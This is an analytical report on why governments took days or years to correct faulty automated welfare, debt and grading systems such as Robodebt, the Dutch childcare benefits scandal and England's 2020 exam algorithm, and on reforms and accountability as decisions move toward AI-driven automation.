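The easiest way for an agency to delay correction was to give the person complaining some relief and keep the system. Australia did this with Masterton and in tribunal cases, Michigan did it with Grant Bauserman, and Arkansas did it with people whose hours it restored and later cut again.

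This method was effective, and averaging continued for 2 years and 8 months after Terry Carney's tribunal ruling against it. The royal commission thought the government's aim in Masterton's case was to avoid a ruling and having to "show its hand", although it did not accuse the department's head, Renée Leon, of bad faith. Amato's case and the class action eventually overcame the tactic.

Withholding documents delayed corrections even longer. The Dutch parliament received Palmen's full memo about 3 years and 8 months after she wrote it. Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), the final report of the Senate committee that investigated Robodebt, devoted a section to the deliberate withholding of information. In both countries, the key documents emerged when inquiries put witnesses under oath or the government gave up its right to keep legal advice secret.

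Redaction is a milder form of the same tactic, because the agency can say it has answered the request. Dutch parents who asked for their own files received redacted copies, and so did the researchers who asked for France's scoring code.

Only the Australian government is known to have released complainants' personal details to the media. Dutch and Michigan officials did not need to discredit complainants this way, because their systems had already labelled many of the people affected as fraudsters or grossly negligent. People with such a label are easy to dismiss as witnesses and may be too ashamed to come forward.

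Before Robodebt was corrected, the Australian government sought to toughen its enforcement. In June 2018, the minister Michael Keenan approved a proposal to stop people with Robodebts from leaving the country, writing, "We can go harder with this measure." His successor, Stuart Robert, defended the scheme in interviews by citing figures on the accuracy of debts that, in the royal commission's view, he knew could not be right. The commission added that cabinet solidarity did not oblige any minister to make false statements.

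Some who resisted correction were not acting in bad faith. Keenan's officials had told him that the scheme's legal basis was sound, and Dutch officials had years of favourable court rulings. But DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) reports that ordinary Dutch civil servants knew what the fraud checks were doing to parents, but nobody heeded their warnings. Colleen Taylor had the same experience at Australia's Department of Human Services. In both countries, people inside the government knew about the problems well before outsiders forced anyone to act.

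### The systems that nobody noticed

Five cases are too few to rank the actors firmly. Without Robodebt, the courts' record would look much weaker, because judges in the Netherlands prolonged the scandal there and the Arkansas ruling let the state try again. There is also no way to test what would have happened if a particular lawyer or member of parliament had not taken an interest.

A bigger problem is that all five systems came to public attention. Nobody has counted the faulty systems that did not, so these cases cannot show what share of errors the courts or the press catch. The study by Redden and colleagues does not solve this. Between February and September 2020, they looked for cancelled systems by asking experts and searching media reports and official documents, and they accept that their list of 61 may be incomplete. Most of the governments involved had no public register of automated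 systems, so there was no total to compare it with.

Legal challenges that fail to change a system are easier to overlook than those that succeed. A person who sues and gets their money back leaves little trace, and the system continues as before. If such cases are common, courts and tribunals are less effective at correcting these systems than the well-known victories suggest.

For the same reason, the intervals are probably too short. The table includes only systems that have been stopped, so the longest-running ones may be missing because they are still in use. The Dutch student grant profile, for example, was used for 11 years before it ended in 2023, so a comparison made in 2022 would have left it out.

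## Whether concentrated harm is corrected faster than dispersed harm

England dropped its grading model four days after students got their results, while Australia kept using income averaging for almost three years after the press exposed it. One possible reason is that the harm was concentrated in England and dispersed in Australia. The hypothesis is that governments correct a system faster when it hurts many people on the same day and those people know it, can find each other, and include voters whom politicians fear.

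"Concentrated" here does not refer to how much each person loses. Dutch parents often owed tens of thousands of euros, yet the all-or-nothing rule lasted about ten years.

### Why large groups often stay silent

People tend to assume that a group with a shared interest will act on it. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups generally will not, even if every member would gain. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they help, and anyone who does help bears the cost. In Olson's terms, it pays one person to act alone only if:

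F × V > C

V is what the whole group would gain, F is the fraction that would go to that person, and C is the cost of winning it.

Under Robodebt, the government took A$751 million from about 381,000 people, an average of A$1,971 each. Suppose a test case costs A$100,000. If it succeeded, the group would recover about 7,500 times the cost, but a member with an average claim who paid for the case alone would lose about A$98,000. A publicly funded legal service brought the actual test cases.

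Olson thought that large groups could organise if members who contributed got a separate, individual reward. The Australian government in effect did the opposite by cancelling the debts of people who challenged them, which gave each person a private reason to stop pursuing the challenge.

Olson's theory explains why people with debts stayed silent better than it explains why students spoke up. The students were also a large group, since the model lowered about 281,000 A-level grades, so group size cannot account for the difference. Two of Olson's qualifications help explain it. A group that already has an organisation for another purpose has done much of the work of organising, and students had schools and colleges where they could compare results. People also do things that take almost no effort, such as voting, without calculating whether their own contribution matters, and emailing an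 MP takes little more effort than that.

Others reject Olson's view of large groups. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argues in *Paradox of Group Size* that large groups can mobilise more easily because they have more resources and potential contributors. A student demonstration needs only a certain number of willing people, and a large university is more likely to have them. Gunnar Trumbull argues that weak, diffuse groups can have a political advantage, according to Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013). Any such advantage probably depends on public sympathy, and welfare recipients had much less of it than students did.

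### What kept people with debts quiet

Research on administrative burden, meaning people's experience of dealing with the state as onerous, explains this in more detail. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines each one: learning costs come from finding out about a service and its requirements, compliance costs are the time and effort of meeting those requirements, and psychological costs are the emotional effects of the encounter. Herd and Moynihan write about access to benefits, but people who dispute a debt face the same costs.

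The royal commission's overview, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, shows that Robodebt imposed all three. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients did not want to ask a former employer for records because that would have meant revealing they had been on benefits.

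The commission concluded that some people paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, "practically or psychologically", to prove otherwise. It also wrote that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. RNZ (2023) reports that others described feeling shame after the government told them they owed money. This testimony does not show how many people kept quiet out of shame or assumed they had made a mistake.

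Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, measured the effect of shame on a related choice, whether to apply for benefits. They surveyed 11,164 people in the United States across four studies. One scale measured internalised stigma with statements such as "I would be ashamed if I received" a given benefit. Among people on low incomes, the percentage willing to apply was 18.8 points lower when internalised stigma was one standard deviation higher. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) calls this self-stigma, meaning that members of a group adopt the public's low opinion of them.

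The result is a correlation, and it concerns applying for a benefit, not disputing a debt. Someone with a debt letter has money to lose and may fight harder than someone deciding whether to apply. People already on benefits reported less internalised stigma than others, which suggests stigma could affect them less. But many people with Robodebts had left the benefit system years before, so this may not apply to them.

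Stigma also affects how much politicians fear a group. Lasky-Fink and colleagues found that people who thought less of benefit recipients were more likely to favour rules that make benefits harder to get. Programmes for the poor carried much more stigma than Social Security, the American pension system that covers nearly everyone. Almost every family expects its children to take exams, so voters could easily imagine themselves in the students' position.

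Shame does not silence everyone. Some people hurt by Robodebt spoke publicly, even after the government released complainants' personal details. Austaxpolicy describes anthropological research on Australian welfare recipients, which found that shame varies with culture, history and place and can be "both corrosive and productive".

### How separate complaints became a pattern

The main difference between Australia and England was whether people learned of the harm on the same day, rather than how many were hurt at about the same time. From September 2016 the Australian department sent 20,000 letters a week, and by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people. But Australia had no equivalent of England's results day, so a person who opened a letter had no reason to think that thousands of others were doing the same.

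Volunteers connected the Australian victims, who had been isolated from one another. The Conversation's *The rise of robodebt* dates the Twitter campaign to 26 December 2016 and credits the activists with inventing the name "robodebt". About 100 accounts wrote roughly half of the early posts, and some 10,000 others engaged with them. The activists' website, Not My Debt, linked victims as a shared lawyer linked the CAF 11 parents in the Netherlands.

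A hundred committed people did most of the work for a group of hundreds of thousands, without any reward that would count as an incentive in Olson's theory. This fits Oliver's argument better than Olson's.

But the pattern was visible by January 2017, when stories of wrong debts saturated the media, according to the royal commission. Income averaging continued for another 34 months, even though recipients knew what had happened and could find each other.

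The Australian government does not seem to have feared a political backlash over Robodebt. The Coalition won the May 2019 election while the scheme was running, which gave ministers little reason to think it would drive them from office. A University of New South Wales study described in Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* found that the media mostly portrayed welfare recipients as cheats in 2016 and as victims by 2023. Much of that change may have followed the correction instead of causing it.

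The London Economic (2020) reports that English ministers received complaints from dozens of MPs in their own Conservative Party within days. The journalist Katy Balls wrote that the prime minister's office had at first supported the algorithm but worried that the row was undermining the party's promise of "levelling up" poorer areas.

### Other reasons for the quick exam reversal

The English government also had a replacement ready. Schools had already submitted teachers' grades, so officials could restore them without assessing anyone again. Kippin and Cairney (2021), in *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, point out that all four UK governments made the same reversal. Teachers' grades alone would have drawn heavy criticism as a first choice, but within a week of the results they had become what Kippin and Cairney call a "lifeline". These grades had been available all summer and ministers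 adopted them only after the outcry, so their availability made the reversal possible but does not explain why ministers wanted it.

Australia also had a substitute, which was to have staff investigate each discrepancy again. But the department could not have checked 20,000 discrepancies a week that way or produced the savings it had promised.

This suggests that money is a stronger rival explanation. The 2015 budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Cancelling the scheme would have left a gap in the budget and raised an embarrassing question about the forecast, even though officials gradually realised that the savings would never reach the promised level. Dutch benefits officials also had to recover the cost of their extra fraud checks.

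Restoring exam grades cost the treasury little. Gavin Williamson had warned that following Scotland would mean "rampant grade inflation", according to The Independent, but the harm from inflated grades fell on universities, employers and students from other years. Employers and students from other years each lost only a little, so, as Olson would predict, they did not organise against the reversal. Universities had more to lose and did complain. The Conversation's *A-levels* describes how the change cast doubt on places they had decided over the previous five days, when the government was still ruling out a U-turn.

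University admissions also forced a quick decision. Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* reports that by the morning of 17 August more than 190,000 18-year-olds in the UK had places on their first-choice courses. Another 85,000 had accepted other places or were still deciding, and each day of delay made it harder to help them. In the debt schemes, the government could wait because the people accused faced the deadlines. Robodebt recipients had weeks to pay, and some took out loans or sold their cars.

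Even with the deadline, ministers could have kept the model and hurried the appeals. Williamson abandoned that plan because, he said, the model had produced "more significant inconsistencies than can be resolved through an appeals process" (quoted in Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*).

Scotland's example probably does least to explain why some corrections took days and others took years. It did give England a formula to copy. Times Higher Education's *Call for rest of UK to follow Scotland and scrap moderated grades* (2020) reports that Scottish pupils got their teachers' grades back but kept any grade the exam body had raised. According to the New Statesman (2020), almost everyone then expected Boris Johnson to do the same sooner or later. But Scotland had no precedent to follow and still reversed seven days after its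 results. If England would otherwise have taken seven days too, the precedent saved three days.

### The students whom the reversal did not help

We can set aside some of these rival explanations by comparing groups within the exam case. The reversal put students with unusually strict teachers at a disadvantage. They faced the same ministers and university deadlines as the students whose grades the model had lowered, but they could not identify themselves as a group, and the government did nothing for them. Home-educated students without a grade knew exactly what had happened, but there were few of them and they had no school to meet in.

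This is good evidence that visibility and numbers mattered, but it is not conclusive, because both groups also lacked an easy remedy. The government had no second set of grades for students with strict teachers, and no grades at all for many who had studied at home.

The following year's exams support the same conclusion. In 2021 the government used teachers' assessments without an algorithm. Kippin and Cairney (2022), in *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*, found that the results were again starkly unequal, but this time the inequality was a chronic problem that attracted little attention. Students no longer had a teacher's grade and a lower official one to compare. But ministers had also already adopted what people had demanded the year before, so they had no obvious concession left to make.

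### Arkansas and the courts

The people whose home care Arkansas cut would have found it hard to hold a mass protest and never did, but the state still stopped using the algorithm.

Seven plaintiffs were enough to win a court ruling that covered everyone in the programme. Legal Aid represented them, which reduced C in Olson's formula to little more than their time and trouble. The size of the cuts gave each of them a strong reason to keep going. Later, press coverage and legislators helped make the change permanent.

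The correction in Arkansas took almost as long as Robodebt's. The Arkansas case shows that a small group can win without mass protest, but it does not contradict the claim that concentrated harm is corrected faster.

Michigan fits the hypothesis less well. The harm there was dispersed and the penalties were lucrative, yet the agency switched off the automatic findings within months of the first lawsuit. Pressure from staff and federal officials can apparently make up for a lack of organised public pressure.

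### Which explanations the cases can separate

| | How people learned of the harm | Where they could compare cases | Effect of stopping on public finances | Exposure to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | All on one day | Schools and colleges | Small | 4 days |
| Michigan fraud findings | Separately, often late | News reports and lawyers | Lost penalty income | 4 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Separately | A shared lawyer, later the press | Less money reclaimed | 2 years 2 months |
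| Arkansas home care | At separate assessments | Legal Aid | Unclear | About 2 years 7 months |
| Robodebt | By separate letters | Social media and a website | Lost planned savings | 2 years 11 months |

The cases count against several simple explanations of why some harms were corrected faster than others. Large groups were among both the fastest and the slowest to get a correction. Heavy losses did not bring the Dutch parents a quick correction, publicity alone did not stop Robodebt, and the Scottish precedent can explain only a few days of the difference in speed.

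The effect of harming everyone on a single day is harder to separate from the effects of the students' other advantages. England was the only case that combined single-day harm with sympathetic victims, a cheap remedy and a deadline that bound the government, and the deadline existed partly because all the students got their results at once. The other UK governments add little independent evidence because they used similar methods in the same summer and watched each other. A better test would be a case where a government hurt many people on one day but had to give up a large sum to put it right.

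## The reforms that followed and the first tests of them

By late 2026 Australia had given its Ombudsman stronger powers, but it still had no general law on automated decisions and no body to audit them. European governments had introduced registers and new rules, though some were voluntary or not yet in force. Britain had also made it easier to automate decisions and recover debts.

### What Australia promised

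The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, some only in principle. It rejected the 57th, on opening cabinet documents to freedom-of-information requests, which it called a "closing observation" rather than a recommendation.

By accepting the recommendations, the government committed to less than it seemed to. The commission had asked it only to "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Elsewhere in its response, the government committed to developing the framework, but it never committed to creating the auditing body. It accepted only in principle the recommendation to restore the six-year limit on government lawsuits over benefit debts, which a 2016 law had removed.

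Officials consulted the public on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). They were still consulting in September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill. It would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to a news article on her website (Kate Chaney, 2026).

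Australians often cannot find out whether an agency automates its decisions. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, iTnews reports. Four disclosed that they did, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

The duty to assist the Ombudsman, which became law in early 2025, requires agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help, even with preliminary inquiries. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, the bill also let the Ombudsman's staff search an agency's electronic records remotely and made it an offence to deny them reasonable assistance. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia called the changes "piecemeal" because the Ombudsman still could not adjudicate complaints. Matthew Groves,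 a law professor, thought them "a small and sensible step" alongside the creation of a new appeals tribunal.

Such a law would have helped in 2017, when officials hid legal advice from the Ombudsman. It would have done less about the Ombudsman's reluctance to comment on legality. A duty to help with inquiries also does not clearly require an agency to report a fault that nobody has asked about.

### The Netherlands and Britain

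The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, though agencies initially had no legal duty to use it. In 2023 the data protection authority became responsible for coordinating how the country's regulators supervise algorithms.

For people with benefit debts, the changes to the hardship rules probably matter more. Parliament had already broadened the hardship clause in 2020. In February 2022 the Council of State began to examine more closely whether official decisions do disproportionate harm. It had previously intervened, in general, only if a decision was plainly unreasonable.

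The most ambitious Dutch plan is to pay most childcare costs directly to providers. Parents would no longer receive advances that the state could reclaim, so even a badly designed fraud check could not leave them with a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The planned start has slipped from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2029.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out how public bodies should describe their algorithms in a public register. The government published it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. This requirement is government policy rather than law, so a missing entry does not make a decision unlawful.

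Parliament meanwhile loosened the rules on automated decisions. British data protection law used to forbid most significant decisions made by software alone, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits them unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

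Another law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, lets the government take benefit debts directly from some people's bank accounts. The government can also require banks to look for accounts that suggest a claimant is ineligible, for example because they have too much in savings. Officials must still investigate before they stop a payment. The government planned to introduce the powers in stages.

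### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Authorities must assign trained people to oversee such a system, assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, and tell people when it is involved in decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

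These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply.

The Act would also not have covered some of the systems in these scandals. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. It would have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, but not the all-or-nothing rule that made the debts so large.

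### The automated cancellation of jobseekers' payments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised job seekers since 2018. A change in the law in April 2022 gave officials new discretion, but the software did not account for it, and 964 unlawful cancellations followed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake to assumptions that nobody checked. Officials at the employment department believed the amendment reflected existing practice. The department's policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked what effects removing the word "must" from the law would have, and called it "critically important" to discuss this. The two agencies met four days later, and the employment department then recorded that they had found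 no effects on Services Australia.

The fault went unnoticed for 17 months, until outside lawyers spotted it in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. It announced nothing at the time. It told the Ombudsman's office in late November and mentioned the pause publicly the next day, in a set of quarterly data.

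The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) says the Ombudsman investigated in response to its complaint. The department had briefed the Ombudsman's office nine days before that complaint, so the briefing and the complaint probably both contributed to the decision to investigate.

The response to Robodebt also delayed a safeguard against similar failures. The 2022 law required the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and bias. After the royal commission reported, the department postponed the framework so that its rules would match the government's future law on automation. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have adopted the rules and revised them later. According to the department, the framework was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

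Besides the problems with the 2022 amendment, the system had software errors. In April 2020 the department's staff found one that kept people in the harshest penalty stage for too long. They fixed it and a related error only in August and September 2023, and the repairs introduced a third. In June 2025 a review by the consulting firm Deloitte concluded that nobody could vouch for the system's decisions.

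The government paused more penalties and budgeted A$44 million for repairs, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The 964 earlier cancellations were made under a different power, which officials expect to start using again in early 2027. Duggan, the department's head, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the remaining penalties will stay paused until safeguards are in place.

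Welfare groups were not reassured. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said that the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a year under the rules it was bringing back. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have lost payments illegally. That is more than 300 times the official figure, presumably because it includes other types of cancellation. The groups have some reason to distrust the power that resumed in October, because the department found in 2024 that its software had been giving people two days too few to get back in touch.

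Compensation has been slow. In 2025 the department said it was contacting people and arranging payments, but it did not start sending batches of invitations to claim until October 2026, four and a half years after the law changed.

### Income apportionment and the law that validated it

The error Terry Carney described, in work periods that overlapped two payment fortnights, came from income apportionment, a much older way of calculating benefits. The law required Centrelink to count income in the fortnight in which a person first earned, derived or received it. But if a payslip overlapped two payment fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, Centrelink often spread the pay evenly over the period the payslip covered.

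Suppose someone stops claiming at the end of a fortnight and starts work the next day. The employer's two-week pay period began a week earlier, so half of it falls within the person's last fortnight on benefits. The first payslip is for A$800. Apportionment puts A$400 of this in the benefit fortnight, although the person earned nothing then. Using the same free area and taper as in the Robodebt example, the false debt is:

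(A$400 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$150

Unlike Robodebt, this method used payslips, which usually cover only a few weeks, so individual errors tended to be smaller. But Centrelink used it from the early 1990s until December 2020, when Parliament's simplification of income reporting put a stop to it. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, which assesses government proposals, it may have affected about 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and owed by about 3 million people. The Ombudsman investigated its legality in 2023, more than two years after the practice ended.

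The courts then considered how officials should have counted the income. Matthew Chaplin, who had received a youth payment, lost in the Full Federal Court in July 2025 and in the High Court in June 2026. The High Court held that if officials cannot tell when someone earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight the person received it, according to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. The department therefore won without defending apportionment. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* reports that, after the first ruling, ministers called apportionment "a genuine misinterpretation of the law".

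In December 2025, before the High Court ruled, parliament made the old debts valid. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* treats the use of apportionment from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020 as lawful. People can apply for a payment of up to A$600 for each affected debt.

The Office of Impact Analysis (2025) set out the government's reasons. Officials would have to review each debt by hand to find the affected ones, which would take thousands of staff many years. The average debt was 19 years old, and about 97% had been fully repaid. Reopening the debts would also distress people who had long forgotten them.

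This is a strong argument against recalculating every debt, but a weaker argument for validating the debts that people still owed. If 3% of the 5.5 million were unpaid, the government could have written off about 165,000 debts without checking whether each was affected. The Dutch government had done something similar when it cancelled students' debts without checking who had really lived at home. ACOSS (2025) welcomed the payments but had long wanted the Australian government to waive the debts.

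The payments also leave some people out. The government announced that debts from 2003 to 2020 would qualify, according to The Point (2025), but the law validates debts going back to 1991. And people must apply, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know how Centrelink calculated a debt two decades ago.

### Earlier warnings or legalised errors

| | Robodebt | Automated cancellations | Income apportionment |
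|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | 964 (official figure) | Up to about 3 million |
| Time in use | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 3 months | More than 29 years |
| What stopped it | A court case | A pause by the department | Simpler income rules |
| What people were offered | Refunds, then compensation | Compensation if they apply | Up to A$600 per debt if they apply |

The cancellations are some evidence that Australia now corrects such errors sooner. The department stopped them without a court case or a press campaign, less than ten months after learning of the problem. Under Robodebt, almost five years passed between the first legal warning and the end of averaging. But outside lawyers noticed the fault by chance, and the Ombudsman learned of it only after the pause.

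A newer case is better evidence that watchdogs act sooner. In November 2025, two years after promising to learn from Robodebt, the government made an automated tool compulsory for setting older people's level of home support, and assessors could not override its results. By April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating. The Senate then passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but by July the lower house had not passed it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes Chaney as saying that the government's own fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

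Income apportionment supports the less hopeful view that governments have learned to make their errors lawful. A person with an affected debt can no longer have it cancelled by showing that the method was illegal, the argument that ended Robodebt. Cost probably explains much of the difference between the two episodes, since reopening millions of debts would be far more expensive than compensating 964 people. But one validating law does not establish a habit, and this one came with payments and an open admission of error.

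The government is also changing the law before it automates. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) objects that such decisions require human judgement about how a disability affects someone's life, and that the bill leaves the content of the safeguards to later guidance. In 2015 officials removed the reference to new legislation from the Robodebt proposal, and the lack of legislation later gave the courts a reason to intervene. If this bill passes, people will find it harder to challenge a decision solely on the ground that a computer made it.

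## Whether the same channels would work under deeper automation

The systems in the main cases mostly applied fixed rules. The disability bill that Australia's government introduced in 2026 would let computers make decisions that involve discretion. Governments can now also use learned models and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through a task in steps, for example by reading a claimant's file, requesting documents and drafting a decision. The people who corrected the older systems might not be able to correct the newer ones.

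### The legibility argument

The main reason for pessimism is an argument in four steps:

1. The systems that outsiders proved wrong ran on legible rules.
2. Outsiders could therefore recalculate the results and name the law that the agency had broken.
3. Learned models and AI agents have no rule that an outsider can write down.
4. Errors in such systems will therefore be harder to prove, and governments will correct fewer of them.

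The proven cases mostly ran on rules that people could understand. Even Arkansas's flowchart was short enough for an expert to follow by hand. But this did not lead to quick corrections. Robodebt's victims understood income averaging almost three years before the government stopped using it. England's exam regulator published its whole formula on results day, but students were protesting about their grades, and probably few of them checked the algebra.

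Outsiders also won several cases without redoing the system's calculations. The court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI although the Dutch state never showed it the risk model, and the Arkansas plaintiffs won because the state had not properly announced its new method. Lawyers could bring either kind of claim against a system that nobody can read. South Africa's High Court has since found the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought that case, and the government has appealed.

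In the Dutch affair, the legal rule was a better target than the model. Parents' lawyers could use the wording of the Childcare Act to challenge the all-or-nothing rule, whereas the regulator's finding against the model did not reduce anyone's debt. Even opaque software applies some law, and claimants can often challenge the official reading of that law without examining the software. This becomes much harder if the law leaves the outcome to judgement, because there may be no misreading to point to. Automating discretionary decisions would therefore make errors harder to correct than replacing simple software with complicated software would.

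Some learned models have a readable rule, as the older French fraud model did, but Rotterdam's was far too large to follow by hand. A language model is even harder to read because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. But officials steer an AI agent largely through written instructions, and a lawyer who obtains an unlawful instruction can quote it in court. An agent can also write reasons for each decision. Like some reasons that officials write, these may not describe what produced the result, but a tribunal can still test whether they justify the decision.

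### What a statistical audit can prove

An audit can show that a system treats groups differently even if no one has read the system's rule. Reporters did this in Sweden using only the outcomes of investigations. But an audit needs many cases.

Suppose that an agency's software refuses 20% of claims from one group and 25% from another. A legal advice centre has 100 files from each group. The standard error, which measures how far the gap between two samples typically strays by chance, is:

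√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points

The real gap is only 5 points, so the centre could not distinguish it from chance. It would need about 560 files from each group for the gap to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The centre's clients would also not be a random sample of claimants. The agency has all the files, so outsiders can audit a system properly only if the agency releases its data or someone forces it to.

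With that access, software is easier to test than a caseworker, who can't be made to forget the first version of a file before judging a second. An auditor can run the same claim through the software twice, changing only the claimant's sex or language, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's model.

Software can also record every input and every version of the rule, although the agencies in these cases often failed to do so. Deeper automation could produce better records, but an agency that expects lawsuits has little reason to volunteer them.

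Audits are least useful when one person wants their money back, because finding that a group's refusal rate is five points too high does not show which refusals were wrong. The Dutch government avoided this problem by repaying all the students its checks had caught, but a court might not order that if the agency resisted.

### Staff who notice

Front-line staff saw some of the faults early, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software loses these warnings. Their value depends on whether managers listen, and in Australia and the Netherlands managers mostly did not.

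The loss of witnesses may matter more. The Robodebt royal commission reconstructed events from officials' emails and questioned the people who wrote them. Its evidence of what officials knew made a second settlement possible. If an AI agent handles the files and nobody reads them, an inquiry may find extensive logs but no official who knew what was happening. The harm to claimants would be the same, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible.

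New Zealand may be moving in this direction. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the country's main public-sector union, warned that the welfare ministry had lost hundreds of staff and could no longer properly monitor its growing use of automated decisions. A law rushed through parliament the year before had already led the ministry to suspend some people's payments wrongly. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, and by its own account staff, not software, had processed that change. Its example is therefore better evidence of the harm from hasty legislation than of the danger of automation. But if overstretched staff could not prevent those errors, a smaller staff is unlikely to catch errors made by software.

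### Test cases and individual reasons

When Australia's government tried to end Madeleine Masterton's test case by cancelling her debt, the recalculation took several weeks. An agency whose software can reassess a file in seconds could try to end every claimant's lawsuit this way, and the faulty system would keep running for everyone else.

A class action is harder to end this way, but its members' cases must have enough in common. A federal judge in Michigan refused to allow one in *Cahoo* because the cases did not. If an AI agent asks each claimant different questions and gives each one different reasons, the government can argue that every case is unique. The claimants' best answer would be that the same model and instructions produced all the decisions, but they would need the agency's records to prove it.

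### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces this rule to the repeal of section 69 of a 1984 law, which had required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts then applied the presumption instead. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the change.

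The Post Office used faulty accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing from branches, the Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis of Horizon's figures.

In theory, a defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence that the software might have malfunctioned, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it had worked. But a sub-postmaster saw only the figures on the branch's screen, while the Post Office and its supplier held the records of known faults. Defendants therefore needed evidence of a fault to obtain the records that could show one. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, points out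 that people who dispute payments with a bank can face the same problem.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Ministry of Justice also blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence when it announced the government's review in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. A stricter rule would not have made the Post Office honest, but it would have made Horizon's faults harder to hide, because the Post Office would have had to show that the system worked before relying on its figures.

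In March 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Conservative peer James Arbuthnot read out a minister's summary of stricter rules elsewhere. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to address the problem through court rules.

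Governments of both main parties have resisted a wider change for the same reason. Hansard's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron quoting a Conservative minister and the Labour minister who followed. Both had warned that computer evidence appears in nearly every case, so changing the presumption could slow the courts. This is a fair objection to making prosecutors prove that every phone and speed camera worked, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which exempted undisputed evidence.

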